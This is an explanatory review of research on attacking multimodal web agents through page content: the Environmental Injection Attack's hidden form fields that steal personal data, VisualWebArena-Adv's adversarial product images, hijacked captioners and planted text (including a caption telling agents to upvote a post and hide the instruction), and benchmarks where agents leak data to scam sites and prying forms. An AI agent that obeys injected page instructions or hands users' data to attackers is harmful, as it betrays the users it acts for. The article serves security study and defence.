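# Attacks on multimodal web agents through page content: the Environmental Injection Attack and VisualWebArena-Adv

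## How a web agent reads a page and what an attacker can change

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task on websites. It observes a page, takes a browser action such as clicking or typing, observes the resulting page, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. The agent's backbone model, a vision-language model that accepts both text and images, interprets each page and chooses the action. Because the page is part of the model's input, anyone who can change the page can influence what the agent does next without contacting the user. Changing a page for this purpose is called environmental injection.

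Two studies used page content to attack web agents that read screenshots as well as text. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) introduced the Environmental Injection Attack (EIA), which adds hidden form fields to a page to collect a user's personal data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) altered product images and text to make the agent pursue an attacker's goal, and released their test tasks as VisualWebArena-Adv (VWA-Adv). Both attacks depend on how the agent reads a page.

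### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest red motorcycle on a classifieds site. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of the agent's loop into four stages.

1. The agent's software builds an observation, typically a screenshot plus a list of the links, buttons and fields that the agent could act on. Each item on the list carries a label, and the search box might be number 4.
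2. The software sends this observation to the backbone model, along with the user's request and the actions so far. The model writes a free-form response, with some reasoning and a recommended action, such as typing "red motorcycle" into element 4.
3. A parser extracts the command from the response and throws the reasoning away.
4. The browser executes the command. A page of search results loads, and the loop starts again with new elements and new numbers.

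Labels can change each time the page is rendered, so a seller who wants every agent to click on his motorcycle can't rely on "click 21", because the listing may be number 17 in the next rendering. If the parser can't find a command in the model's response, the browser does nothing, even if the attacker has misled the model.

In *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), an agent can only click, hover, type, press keys, manage tabs, open an address, go back or forward, scroll, and stop with an answer. A harmless click and one that places an order are the same action. The agent receives the current page but not the site's database, so it has little to check a listing against except what the page shows.

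### What the model receives

Agents differ in which version of the page they pass to the model, and many pass several at once.

- The page's HTML source, or the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from that source. This is thorough and very long. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, give the example of a page with 423 elements. Its HTML came to 186,490 tokens (the small units in which a model processes its input), against 1,445 for the screenshot.
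- The accessibility tree, a shorter structured version of the page meant for screen readers and other assistive technology.
- The screenshot, which is roughly what a person would see.
- A screenshot with numbered marks. A script draws a box with a number around every element that the agent can act on, and the model answers with the number.
- Image captions. A separate model, the captioner, describes each picture in words, and the software inserts the description into the text version of the page.

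Captions help a model a lot with small, low-resolution pictures, even when it already has the screenshot, and a page of search results can hold twenty such pictures. When Koh and colleagues added captions to a text-only GPT-4 agent, its success rate rose from 7.25% to 12.75%. Those results are from early 2024 and don't show how well current agents perform, but they explain why designers added captioners.

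The inputs an agent uses determine which of an attacker's changes reach it. An invisible form field appears in the HTML but not in the screenshot. Altered pixels in a photo reach the screenshot and the captioner without changing the HTML. If the captioner then misdescribes the photo, the backbone model receives the error as ordinary text.

### SeeAct's two stages

Liao and colleagues attacked SeeAct, a web agent built by Zheng and colleagues. SeeAct splits each decision into two calls to the model. In the first, action generation, the model describes the next action in words. For the task of renting a truck at the lowest rate, it might describe moving the cursor to the "Find Your Truck" button and clicking. In the second, action grounding, the model matches that description to an element on the page.

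A browser needs three things to act: an element *e*, an operation *o* such as a click, and a value *v*, such as the text to type. Write *i* for the screenshot, *h* for the HTML, *T* for the user's task and *A* for the earlier actions, and let a prime mark a description in words. Then action generation is

(e′, o′, v′) = π₁(i, T, A)

and action grounding is

(e, o, v) = π₂(i, h, (e′, o′, v′), T, A).

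The HTML appears only in the formula for grounding. By default, action generation works from the screenshot alone.

Grounding was SeeAct's weak point even without an attacker. Simple string parsing recovers the operation and the value reasonably well, but finding the right element among hundreds is hard. Of the several methods Zheng and colleagues tried, the best used multiple-choice questions. A small ranking model picks the 50 most likely elements, the software presents them as HTML snippets in groups of 17, and the backbone model chooses one or answers "none". The agent still did 20–30% worse with this method than when people matched the elements by hand.

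Suppose an attacker adds an invisible field to the motorcycle seller's contact form. The screenshot looks normal, so action generation still describes the correct action, which is to type the buyer's email address into the email field. Grounding then has to choose from a list of options in which two entries could pass for the email field, the real one and the attacker's. The invisible field can change where the agent types but not what it set out to type, because that decision came from a screenshot in which the field doesn't appear.

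### Recorded pages and working sites

The two studies used different test material. Liao and colleagues used *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of recorded tasks. Crowd workers proposed tasks on 137 popular websites in 31 domains, then carried them out while a tool recorded every step. The collection has 2,350 tasks, averaging 7.3 actions each, on pages with an average of 1,135 elements. It includes a saved copy of the page for each step, so researchers can alter the copy and ask an agent for its next action without touching a live site.

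The pages are real, but the recording follows only one route through them. An agent that takes a different but equally sensible route counts as wrong. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues found live testing a better indicator of true performance. Liao and colleagues list the offline setting among their study's limitations.

Wu and colleagues used VisualWebArena, which consists of working websites that researchers run on their own machines. There is a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, a shop with product data from Amazon, and a Reddit-style forum with 31,464 posts. All 910 tasks require the agent to understand images. The agent's actions take effect on these sites. If it buys the wrong blanket, an automatic check can find the mistake by looking up the latest order. Researchers can therefore follow a hijacked agent to the end of its task. Koh and colleagues made the sites deterministic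 so that others could reproduce the results, whereas a commercial site may reorder its listings between visits.

### Instructions, fields and pictures

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, so the system receives instructions that its user didn't give. Liao and colleagues credit the idea to a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and others, and describe EIA as a form of indirect prompt injection.

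In the simplest case, an assistant calls a tool, such as an email search, that returns a block of text. The attacker controls only some words in that text, and the attack works if the model treats them as instructions. On a web page, an attacker can control more, because the agent acts on the same page that it reads. An attacker who injects a form field can choose its position, size and style, and where to send whatever the agent types into it. Liao and colleagues therefore put more effort into making the injection fit the page than into wording the instruction.

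A change to a page can also work without containing an instruction. If a doctored photo makes a black motorcycle look red to the model, the agent may follow the user's request exactly and still buy the wrong one. Wu and colleagues call this illusioning, and use goal misdirection for attacks that make the agent pursue something the user never asked for. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages could help against goal misdirection, but the doctored photo contains no instruction to ignore.

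### Who can change the page

In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) sort attackers by their privileges on the site. Some have developer or administrator access and can edit the page's code, while others are ordinary users who can only upload content.

EIA requires someone who can edit a site's code. Liao and colleagues suggest that a dishonest developer could add the field during a routine update, or that an honest developer could build the site with a software library that somebody else has tampered with. They support the library scenario by citing the backdoor found in XZ, a compression library widely used on Linux. Zhang and colleagues consider this level of access often unrealistic. The XZ case shows that attackers can get into widely used software, but XZ isn't a web-page library, and one case isn't enough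 to estimate how often shops and airlines serve compromised pages. The scenario seems rare but serious, since a single poisoned library could reach many sites.

The attacker in VWA-Adv is an ordinary user of the site, such as a motorcycle seller who can change the photo or text of his own listing but not anyone else's. Wu and colleagues point out that he may prefer to change the photo, because buyers can read a strange description, while small changes to a photo are hard to notice and easy to deny. He doesn't know where on the page his listing will appear or what will surround it. Neither he nor the dishonest developer knows in advance what a particular user will ask for, so both need an attack that works across many requests.

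### Access to the model, and how far a pixel may move

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to the page. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how its output would respond to any small change in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but can still prepare the attack on a similar model whose parameters are public and hope that it also works on the target.

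EIA requires no such calculation. It uses HTML and plain sentences, so the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. Wu and colleagues had white-box access to the captioner, whose parameters anyone can download. They had only black-box access to backbone models such as GPT-4V, so they used four public image-and-text models as stand-ins. Zhang and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by arguing that many popular agents run on open models. That's fair for those agents, but an attacker targeting an agent that runs on a proprietary model has to develop the attack on other models and rely on it transferring.

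The attacker calculates a perturbation, a set of small changes to an image's pixels. Computers usually store a pixel as three colour values, each from 0 to 255. Wu and colleagues allowed each value to change by at most 16 levels, so a value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/256, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest change as a fraction of the full scale.

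The bound limits how much each colour value can change, not how many can change. A thumbnail of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, and the attacker may shift every one in whichever direction helps. The standard method, projected gradient descent, finds the direction for each value that brings the model's output closer to the target, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 5,000 steps.

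Researchers in this field commonly treat 16/256 as small enough to escape notice, but this is a convention and studies vary. Han and colleagues used 16/255, which is nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues allowed 32/255, so the same value of 120 could become anything from 88 to 152. A bigger budget makes the attack easier but also makes the tampering easier to see.

### What counts as a successful attack

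All of these studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked trials in which the attacker succeeds, but they define success differently.

| Study | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | At one step, the agent picks the injected field and types a value that closely matches the correct one (similarity above 0.95) |
| Wu and colleagues | When the agent stops, the state of the site or the agent's answer meets the attacker's goal |
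| Zhang and colleagues | The model's output matches the attacker's target command exactly |
| Han and colleagues, single step | The browser executes the click on the attacker's item |
| Han and colleagues, whole task | The agent goes on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider |

An attack success rate (ASR) can count model outputs, executed clicks or completed tasks, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues, for example, report that a single attack against SeeAct scored 90.0% for executed clicks and 86.9% for completed tasks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on such "apples-to-oranges" comparisons. Their running example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its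 safety rules, but the argument also applies to web agents.

ASR depends on which trials are counted as well as on how it is defined. Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack, and Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that their best agent could do. Liao and colleagues applied no such filter to their 177 test steps, so an agent too weak to fill in a form would have a low ASR in their study without being any safer.

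## Hidden form fields that collect personal data

Liao and colleagues first posted their paper on EIA in September 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their attacker, a dishonest developer or the author of a contaminated library, wants either a single piece of personally identifiable information (PII), such as an email address or a card number, or the user's entire request to the agent. The entire request usually reveals more. For example, a request to book a flight from Columbus to Los Angeles on May 15, with an email address for the booking, shows where and when someone will travel and how to reach them.

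The attacker has to design the attack from the page alone, without knowing the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. The attack must also let the agent finish its task, because a user whose order failed might look into it and stop using the site.

### One extra field on a checkout page

The paper's main example is a GameStop page with a field for the recipient's name. The attacker adds a second, invisible field and a sentence to tell the agent that the recipient's name belongs there. The agent types the name into the attacker's field, then continues with the purchase.

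Liao and colleagues describe the altered page with a formula:

h* = E(h, PI, α, β)

Here *h* is the original HTML and *h** is the version the agent receives. PI stands for "persuasive instruction", the sentence aimed at the agent, and is unrelated to PII. α is the opacity of the added element, β is its position, and E is the method of adding it.

One method, form injection, adds a new form and puts the instruction either in the form's text or in its aria-label, an attribute that describes an element to screen readers. The other, mirror injection, copies the real field, including its style and naming, and adds the instruction in an attribute such as the aria-label. On the GameStop page, mirroring gives the model two almost identical name fields to choose between. It also works on pages that collect data without a conventional form.

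Opacity runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully visible), and the standard attack uses 0. An invisible element still takes up space, and in one version of the GameStop page it leaves an odd white gap above "Recipient Name". The researchers adjusted the field's size and position by hand to make the page look like the original.

Positions are labeled relative to the real field, P₀. P₊₁ is just above it and P₋₁ is just below. P₊₂ and P₊₃ are higher in the DOM tree, P₋₂ and P₋₃ are lower, and P₊∞ and P₋∞ are the top and bottom of the page.

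A form normally sends its data when someone clicks a button, but an extra click could disrupt the agent's task. The attacker's script therefore sends the text automatically once the agent stops typing, then deletes the field.

### Where the field works best

The researchers tested the attack on 177 steps involving PII from Mind2Web's recorded tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked out candidate steps, and people checked them. SeeAct then attempted each step with three backbone models, GPT-4V and two open Llava models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. A script added the fields, so the researchers did not have to fit them to most pages by hand.

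These are the attack success rates for GPT-4V.

| Position of the added field | Form, instruction in text | Form, instruction in aria-label | Mirrored field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of page (P₊∞) | 46% | 55% | 44% |
| P₊₃ | 42% | 52% | 53% |
| P₊₂ | 52% | 58% | 61% |
| Just above (P₊₁) | 67% | 55% | 70% |
| Just below (P₋₁) | 66% | 40% | 25% |
| P₋₂ | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| P₋₃ | 33% | 37% | 21% |
| Bottom of page (P₋∞) | 12% | 18% | 4% |
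| Mean | 45% | 44% | 38% |

The best result, 70%, is about 124 of the 177 steps. Moving the mirrored field from just above the real one to just below it cut the rate to 25%. Liao and colleagues attribute this partly to order, since the model reaches the attacker's field first when it is above, which is plausible for two nearly identical fields. The same move barely changed the rate for the form with its instruction in the text (67% to 66%). Perhaps an explicit instruction makes up for coming second, but they didn't test this.

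Mirroring did worst when averaged over all positions. But this attacker can edit the page and choose the position, so the result at the best position matters more than the average. Automatic placement may also understate what a careful attacker could do. The field blended in almost perfectly on five pages, including the hand-fitted GameStop page. The attack worked on four of them, but five pages are too few for a reliable rate.

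### Why an invisible field can't get the whole request

When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the user's full request, the success rate was 0% for every model and position, because SeeAct decides what to type based on the screenshot, before it looks at the HTML.

At the GameStop name field, action generation has already settled on the recipient's name when action grounding receives the altered HTML, with its hidden demand for the full request. In the notation of the previous section, where primes mark descriptions in words, this stage is now

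(e*, o*, v*) = π₂(i, h*, (e′, o′, v′), T, A).

Only *h** has changed. The description (e′, o′, v′) still specifies typing a name. Grounding sometimes picks the attacker's field, but the attacker then gets only the name, not the request.

To change what the agent types, the attacker has to influence action generation, which means putting something in the screenshot. In a variant called Relaxed-EIA, the researchers raised the opacity from 0 to 0.2, so the text showed faintly. They used a form with the instruction in its text, partly in capitals and presented as an identity check. Action generation became

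(e′*, o′*, v′*) = π₁(i*, T, A),

where *i** is the screenshot of the altered page. If the model reads the faint text and obeys it, *v′** is the full request, and grounding can type that into the attacker's field.

This attack worked on GPT-4V in up to 16% of steps (about 28 of 177), with the form at P₋₃. The success rate was 0% for both Llava models. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4V being better at reading text in images and following instructions. GPT-4V sometimes chose the attacker's field but typed something other than the full request, so choosing the field didn't always cause a leak.

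The 0% result depends on SeeAct's default design. If an agent used HTML to decide what to type as well as where, the invisible sentence could influence what it typed. Such an agent might be more vulnerable, but Liao and colleagues tested only SeeAct.

### Scanners, warnings and human supervision

The researchers ran the altered pages through VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and it flagged none of them. They say such tools look for malicious code, while EIA adds harmless-looking sentences. That could explain why the instruction wasn't flagged, but the attack also includes code, a script that sends data to an outside site. The result doesn't show that other security tools would miss the attack too.

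Liao and colleagues also tried three defensive prompts, which warned the agent about prompt injection and told it to rely on what the screenshot showed. The prompts barely changed the attack's success rates. They suggest this is because the injected instruction looks like ordinary guidance and the model lacks a clear standard for what a normal website should contain. The advice about the screenshot is also weak against mirroring, because the screenshot does contain a recipient-name field and the agent can type into the copy while appearing to follow the advice.

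Removing every invisible element from a page could break the site, because many legitimate elements start out invisible and fade in later. Training models to ignore instructions in page content could also backfire, since agents need labels that explain what a field is for. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Environmental Injection Attack paper didn't measure how many sites would break. A narrower rule that only stops agents from typing into a field while it is invisible might break far fewer sites.

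After a successful theft, the agent usually took its next step correctly, which gives the user little reason to suspect anything. The test covered only that step, so it can't rule out problems later in the task.

Liao and colleagues think close supervision is essential for tasks involving PII, and suggest that agents ask permission before entering sensitive data. Someone watching carefully could spot faint text or a strange gap, but they might miss it, especially at the bottom of a page they haven't scrolled through. If the attacker has fitted an invisible field well, there may be nothing to see. Constant watching also defeats much of the purpose of an agent, and a user who books a flight while driving can't do it. A permission request would help only if it showed which field was about to receive the data, because the user already expects the agent to enter the recipient's name.

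### The attacker already controls the page

The main objection to EIA is that an attacker who can edit a page's code doesn't need it, because they can add an ordinary script that copies whatever a visitor types into the real name field. Such a script works on people as well as agents and doesn't depend on a model choosing the wrong field. Liao and colleagues concede that, under the same assumptions, traditional web attacks can also steal the specific PII that an agent types.

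The 70% result shows how poorly GPT-4V told a real field from a copy, but this weakness doesn't make a compromised checkout page much more dangerous than it already was.

The Environmental Injection Attack paper bases its claim to novelty on stealing the full request that a user gives the agent. A person browsing the site would never type that request into it, so an ordinary script that reads form fields couldn't collect it. But the evidence that the attack can steal full requests is much weaker. The best success rate was 16%, on one model, using injected text that a person could see.

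A site receives much of a typical request in the normal course of a task. By the end of a flight booking, the airline's pages have the route, date and email address, and a tampered library on those pages could collect them one by one. Stealing the request gives an attacker the most additional information when it contains details the agent wouldn't otherwise give the site, such as the user's maximum budget or the reason for the trip. Liao and colleagues also suggest that similar injections could make an agent buy the wrong item, which ordinary data theft can't do, but they didn't test this.

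### Saved pages and three models

Every result above comes from testing a single step on a saved page. On a live site, an agent might recover from an error or never reach the form. The researchers also used only one injection point per page, so a determined attacker might do better than their figures suggest. In a 2026 re-test, Han and colleagues adapted EIA to make agents click on things, so their results don't show how well the data theft works.

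Liao and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The best attack's raw success rates are consistent with this, at 70% with GPT-4V, 49% with the larger Llava and 16% with the smaller one. But these rates also depend on how well each model can fill in a form, and without any attack the three models got 78%, 55% and 10% of steps right.

The pattern disappears when the attack rates are compared with those baselines. The best attack rate was about nine-tenths of the normal success rate for both GPT-4V and the larger Llava. The smaller Llava filled in the attacker's field more often than it completed the step correctly on a clean page. Three models, two of them from the same family, are too few to establish a trend, but the data do show that GPT-4V's greater competence didn't protect it.

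### Fake sites and nosy forms

Later studies tested newer models against attackers who run their own sites instead of having to tamper with someone else's. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) built Scammer4U, a benchmark of 91 attacker-controlled websites and 10 benign ones. They gave agents a fictional user's personal profile, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, and ran about 7,500 sessions.

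With no privacy guidance, critical data reached the attacker in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 61.0% with GPT-5 mini, 82.3% with Llama 4 Scout and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. Unlike in EIA, the agent in these sessions is on a scam site and shouldn't hand over the data at all, whereas on EIA's altered GameStop page it is right to enter the name and its only error is choosing the wrong field.

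Warnings helped more here than against EIA, perhaps because a fake site offers clues that an agent can notice. When a prompt told agents to stop before submitting and consider whether the site was safe, the overall leakage rate fell from 72.7% to 49.4%. Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 24.0%, but Llama 4 Scout's fell only to 77.4%. Roy and colleagues found that agents still submitted critical data in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had flagged the site as suspicious, compared with 66.1% of those in which they had voiced no suspicion.

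The benchmark's 0% leakage on benign sites may partly reflect the study's definition, which counts a leak when data reaches an attacker's address. The benign sites asked for the same information for legitimate reasons, so a useful agent should have supplied at least some of it. This makes it harder to interpret the 0% as proof that the attacks cause the leaks, as Roy and colleagues do.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, reports much less alarming results. It rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scams deceived the models in 11–35% of runs. Agents went ahead in 28% of runs with scams designed to obtain a payment, but in only 2% of runs with scams designed to obtain credentials, card details or wallet access. Newer models may have become more careful with sensitive data, but the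 two sets of figures don't measure progress directly because the sites differ and ScamWorld always shows a warning sign before the final action.

The attack in *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a fake site either. The attacker runs a real site and controls only the fields, help text and error messages of a visible form. Suppose a user wants to return a product and gives the agent the item's name, the purchase date and the reason. The form also asks for a detail the user didn't give, such as an order number, which the agent can find only by searching the user's logged-in account. While searching, the agent also reads payment details and other records. The attacker then uses the form to suggest that extra information would speed things up, and the agent fills in optional fields with what it has read.

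The researchers tested three agent frameworks (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and GPT 5.4 and 5.4 Mini. They did not test every combination, and DoBrowser used Gemini 3 Flash instead of the 2.5 models. Their overall figure of about 37% unauthorised disclosure combines two average scores from completed tasks, so it is not the share of runs with a leak. The scores were 36.2% for excess information about the user and 38.6% for information about other people, such as travelling companions. The first score reflects how many kinds of sensitive data the agent gave away and how sensitive they were, and the second is the share of listed third-party details that it disclosed.

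Cheong and colleagues call the missing item the primary driver of these leaks, but some of their results don't fit that explanation. In the job application, three models made up an email address instead of looking for the real one. In travel booking, several models disclosed more when nothing was missing. In product returns, leading help text caused leaks without any missing item, raising Sonnet 4.6's score for excess information from 2.6% to 91.9%. GPT 5.4 reached 85.8% on the same form and Haiku 4.5 only 24.0%, while GPT 5.4 Mini and both Gemini models stayed at zero. The strongest Claude and GPT models leaked most on this form, which fits the claim about capability better than the EIA data do, although Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't follow the pattern.

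An agent can reveal personal information even when nobody is trying to get it. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents learned a private fact about the user on one site and then had to choose an option on another. An agent that had seen the user's trade union membership, for example, might register for an event through the union when a general option would have worked. Agents revealed the fact through their choices in 61.1% of sessions, despite an instruction not to disclose personal details.

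Cheong and colleagues propose limiting leaks through forms with a second model that checks each field just before submission and clears optional entries it can't trace to material the user supplied. In their tests, this cut the score for excess information from 32.4% to 1.2% without reducing task success. They think human approval at that point is less useful, because the agent has already read the sensitive records and the user sees a form that looks complete.

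EIA would probably get past such a check, because the user did supply the name that the agent types into the hidden GameStop field, and the script sends it before the agent submits anything. A defence against EIA has to act before the agent starts typing and check where the data is going as well as what it is.

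## Altered product images and text that redirect the agent

The motorcycle seller can change the photo and description in his own listing, though he can't add a hidden field to the classifieds site. Wu and colleagues tested how far such changes can steer a buyer's agent. They first posted the study in June 2024 with two image attacks, then revised and retitled it for the ICLR conference as *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The revision added a text attack, used GPT-4o as the main backbone model, and tested agents that check their own work.

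### Two goals for every task

Each of the 200 VWA-Adv tasks has a user's goal and an attacker's goal, which must have different success criteria. To build a task, the researchers sampled one from VisualWebArena and kept the user's request or rewrote it to suit the attack. They picked the trigger image at random from the images that the best agent of the time had seen while doing the task. Then they chose a template from a list, wrote an attacker's goal to fit it, and added an automatic check for whether the agent had reached that goal.

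Fifteen of the templates are for illusioning, such as making an item appear to have a different colour, price, mileage, star rating or seller. Ten are for goal misdirection, such as getting the agent to add the item to the cart, upvote a post, or offer a higher price when the user asked for a lower one.

The two kinds of attack overlap more than their definitions suggest. In one example, the page lists a jet ski at $3,500, and the attacker's false caption gives the price as $500. This is illusioning, but the caption also includes an instruction to ignore the labelled price. Training a model to disregard instructions on web pages might therefore help against some illusioning too.

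Two experimental choices raise the attack success rate (ASR). The researchers kept only tasks that their best agent could complete, because it completed just 17% of all VisualWebArena tasks and they wanted to separate the attack's success from the agent's ability. They also started each run on the page with the trigger image, whereas a real seller has to wait for an agent to find the listing. The ASR is therefore the chance that the attack works once a fairly capable agent is looking at the altered item. The first choice matters less as agents improve, but the second will still raise the ASR.

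Even on these tasks, GPT-4V with captions completed only 82% without an attack. The researchers attributed the failures to random variation in the model's API, which persisted at the most predictable setting. If so, rerunning the tasks can change a fair number of results, and differences of a few points between two conditions deserve caution.

### Planted text and a hijacked captioner

The simplest attack puts the attacker's message directly into the page's text. It succeeded in 40% of runs against GPT-4o, even though the model also had a screenshot showing the true picture and every task required it to look at images.

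Planted text leaves a strange sentence for human buyers to read. The captioner attack delivers the same kind of message while leaving the listing's words alone. It works on agents with an open captioner, such as the LLaVA model in the first version of the study. The attacker chooses a false caption *z* and searches for a perturbation δ of the photo *x* that makes the captioner write it:

maximise log p(z | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/256

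Here p is the probability that the captioner assigns to *z* given the altered photo. The captioner writes one token at a time, so log p is a sum with one term per token, and an attacker who has the captioner's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects that sum. The researchers ran projected gradient descent, saved images along the way, and kept the one whose caption needed the fewest edits to match *z*.

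The false caption can be a paragraph of instructions, such as to upvote a post before doing anything else and not to mention the instruction. The backbone model receives this paragraph as ordinary text, presented as the description of a picture. The researchers published 12 sample targets, and the captioner reproduced 11 of them word for word.

Against GPT-4o, this attack succeeded in 31% of runs, compared with 40% for planted text. With an open captioner, someone who controls only a photo therefore has almost as much influence over the agent as someone who can write on the page. Wu and colleagues put the computing time at about an hour per image on a single GPU, which is unlikely to deter a dishonest seller.

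### Attacking a closed model through CLIP

If the agent has no open captioner, the attacker has to mislead the backbone model's vision. The attacker can't calculate how changing each pixel affects GPT-4o's output, so Wu and colleagues used CLIP models as substitutes. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so a photo of a red motorcycle ends up close to the words "a red motorcycle". Many vision-language models contain a similar image encoder, so a photo that misleads several CLIP models may also mislead a model that the attacker can't inspect.

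The attacker writes a false description *z* and a description *z⁻* of what the photo really shows. For a black motorcycle, these might be "a red motorcycle" and "a black motorcycle". The objective is

maximise Σᵢ [cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/256

where Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the *i*-th CLIP model, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The first term pulls the photo towards the false description, and the second pushes it away from the true one. The sum runs over four CLIP models.

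Using the true description and four CLIP models made the attack much more effective. On a measure of how well the altered photos produced the attacker's caption, the full method scored 71%, compared with 46% without the true description and between 9% and 31% with one CLIP model instead of four. The method also required computing the perturbation on a version of the photo shrunk to 180 pixels.

The attack makes some use of closed models. The researchers saved several versions of each photo, asked vision-language models to describe them, and had GPT-4 pick the version whose description was closest to the false one. Their code runs the attack separately for each of the four backbone models. A seller could do the same with an ordinary API account but would have to guess which model buyers' agents use.

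### Where the 67% comes from

These are the results for GPT-4o in the 2025 version.

| Attack | Who writes the captions | Captions carrying the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | – | – | 40% |
| Captioner attack | Open captioner | 92% | 31% |
| CLIP attack | GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| CLIP attack | Nobody | – | 10% |

The abstract of *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* reports attack success rates of "up to 67%". The 67% is the captioner attack's success rate against GPT-4V; its rate against GPT-4o was 31%. The abstract describes the targets as agents built on black-box models, which is true of GPT-4V, but the captioner attack required white-box access to the captioner. The highest success rate for a black-box image attack on GPT-4o was 19%. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 67% as a rate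 for "visual web-browsing agents" without mentioning GPT-4V or the captioner.

The paper's first version gave a headline figure of 75%, which was the attack's success rate against GPT-4V on illusioning tasks alone. The rate on goal misdirection was 57%. The later headline figure of 67% lies between the two, as a combined rate would, so the drop isn't evidence that the attack became weaker.

The first version also compared three models, with these results over whole tasks.

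| | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's goal, no attack, with captions | 82% | 62% | 61% |
| Captioner attack, illusioning | 75% | 56% | 58% |
| Captioner attack, goal misdirection | 57% | 28% | 45% |
| User's goal, no attack, no captions | 60% | 44% | 46% |
| CLIP attack, no captions, illusioning | 21% | 12% | 18% |

With the captioner attack, illusioning succeeded almost as often as each agent normally succeeded at its task. That makes sense, because a misled agent still has to shop competently. Misdirection succeeded less often than illusioning on all three models, and only half as often on Gemini.

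GPT-4o combined a high success rate on users' goals with a low attack success rate, which contradicts the EIA study's idea that more capable models are more vulnerable. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the developer and the user outrank text from untrusted sources. This is plausible, but they couldn't isolate the effect of the training. If they are right, GPT-4o's advantage should be larger on misdirection than on simple false descriptions, which contain no instructions.

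Removing the open captioner also protects an agent, because it rules out the captioner attack and leaves the attacker with the weaker CLIP attack. But in the first version, removing it lowered the three agents' success rates on ordinary tasks by 15 to 22 percentage points.

### Small pictures and truthful text

The CLIP attack worked about twice as often when GPT-4o wrote its own captions as when it used none. To write a caption, the model receives the altered photo by itself. Without captions, it sees the photo only as part of a screenshot, where it takes up less than 5% of the pixels. The researchers had computed the perturbation on the photo alone, and Zhang and colleagues later argued that ignoring the surrounding page severely limits such attacks.

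To find out what weakened the attack, Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank background, with the altered one first. They asked the model to select the first picture that matched the attacker's false description. They varied the sizes of the pictures and the screenshot, and whether the pictures came with text describing the originals.

| Pictures | Screenshot | ASR with accompanying text | ASR with pictures alone |
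|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 512 pixels | 38% | 55% |
| 256 pixels | 2048 pixels | 33% | 40% |
| 128 pixels | 512 pixels | 22% | 45% |
| 128 pixels | 2048 pixels | 13% | 29% |

Truthful text lowered the rate at every size. It gives the model a second source of information about the item, which the perturbation does not change. A black motorcycle should be harder to pass off as red when the listing's title includes the word "black" than when its text mentions no colour.

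Larger pictures helped the attacker, but the share of the screenshot they filled doesn't fully explain why. With other text present, the attack succeeded more often with a 256-pixel picture in the large screenshot (33%) than with a 128-pixel picture in the small one (22%), although the 256-pixel picture filled a smaller share. Perhaps shrinking a picture to 128 pixels destroys some of the perturbation. Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be more vulnerable than websites.

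### Tracing the attack through the agent

The 2025 version introduces Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE) to show which part of an agent failed, which a single ASR can't do. ARE represents the agent as a graph. The nodes are the environment and the agent's components, such as the captioner and the policy model, which proposes actions. The edges show what each node passes to the next. Each edge *e* has a weight λ(e), the share of runs in which the information passed along it reflects the attacker's goal. An edge from an altered photo has a weight of 1, and one from untouched text has a weight of 0.

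For GPT-4o under the captioner attack, the main path is

altered photo → (1.00) captioner → (0.92) policy model → (0.31) final result

In 100 runs, the captioner would pass on the attacker's text 92 times, and the agent would reach the attacker's goal in 31 of those runs. The policy model would therefore stop about two thirds of the attacks that got past the captioner.

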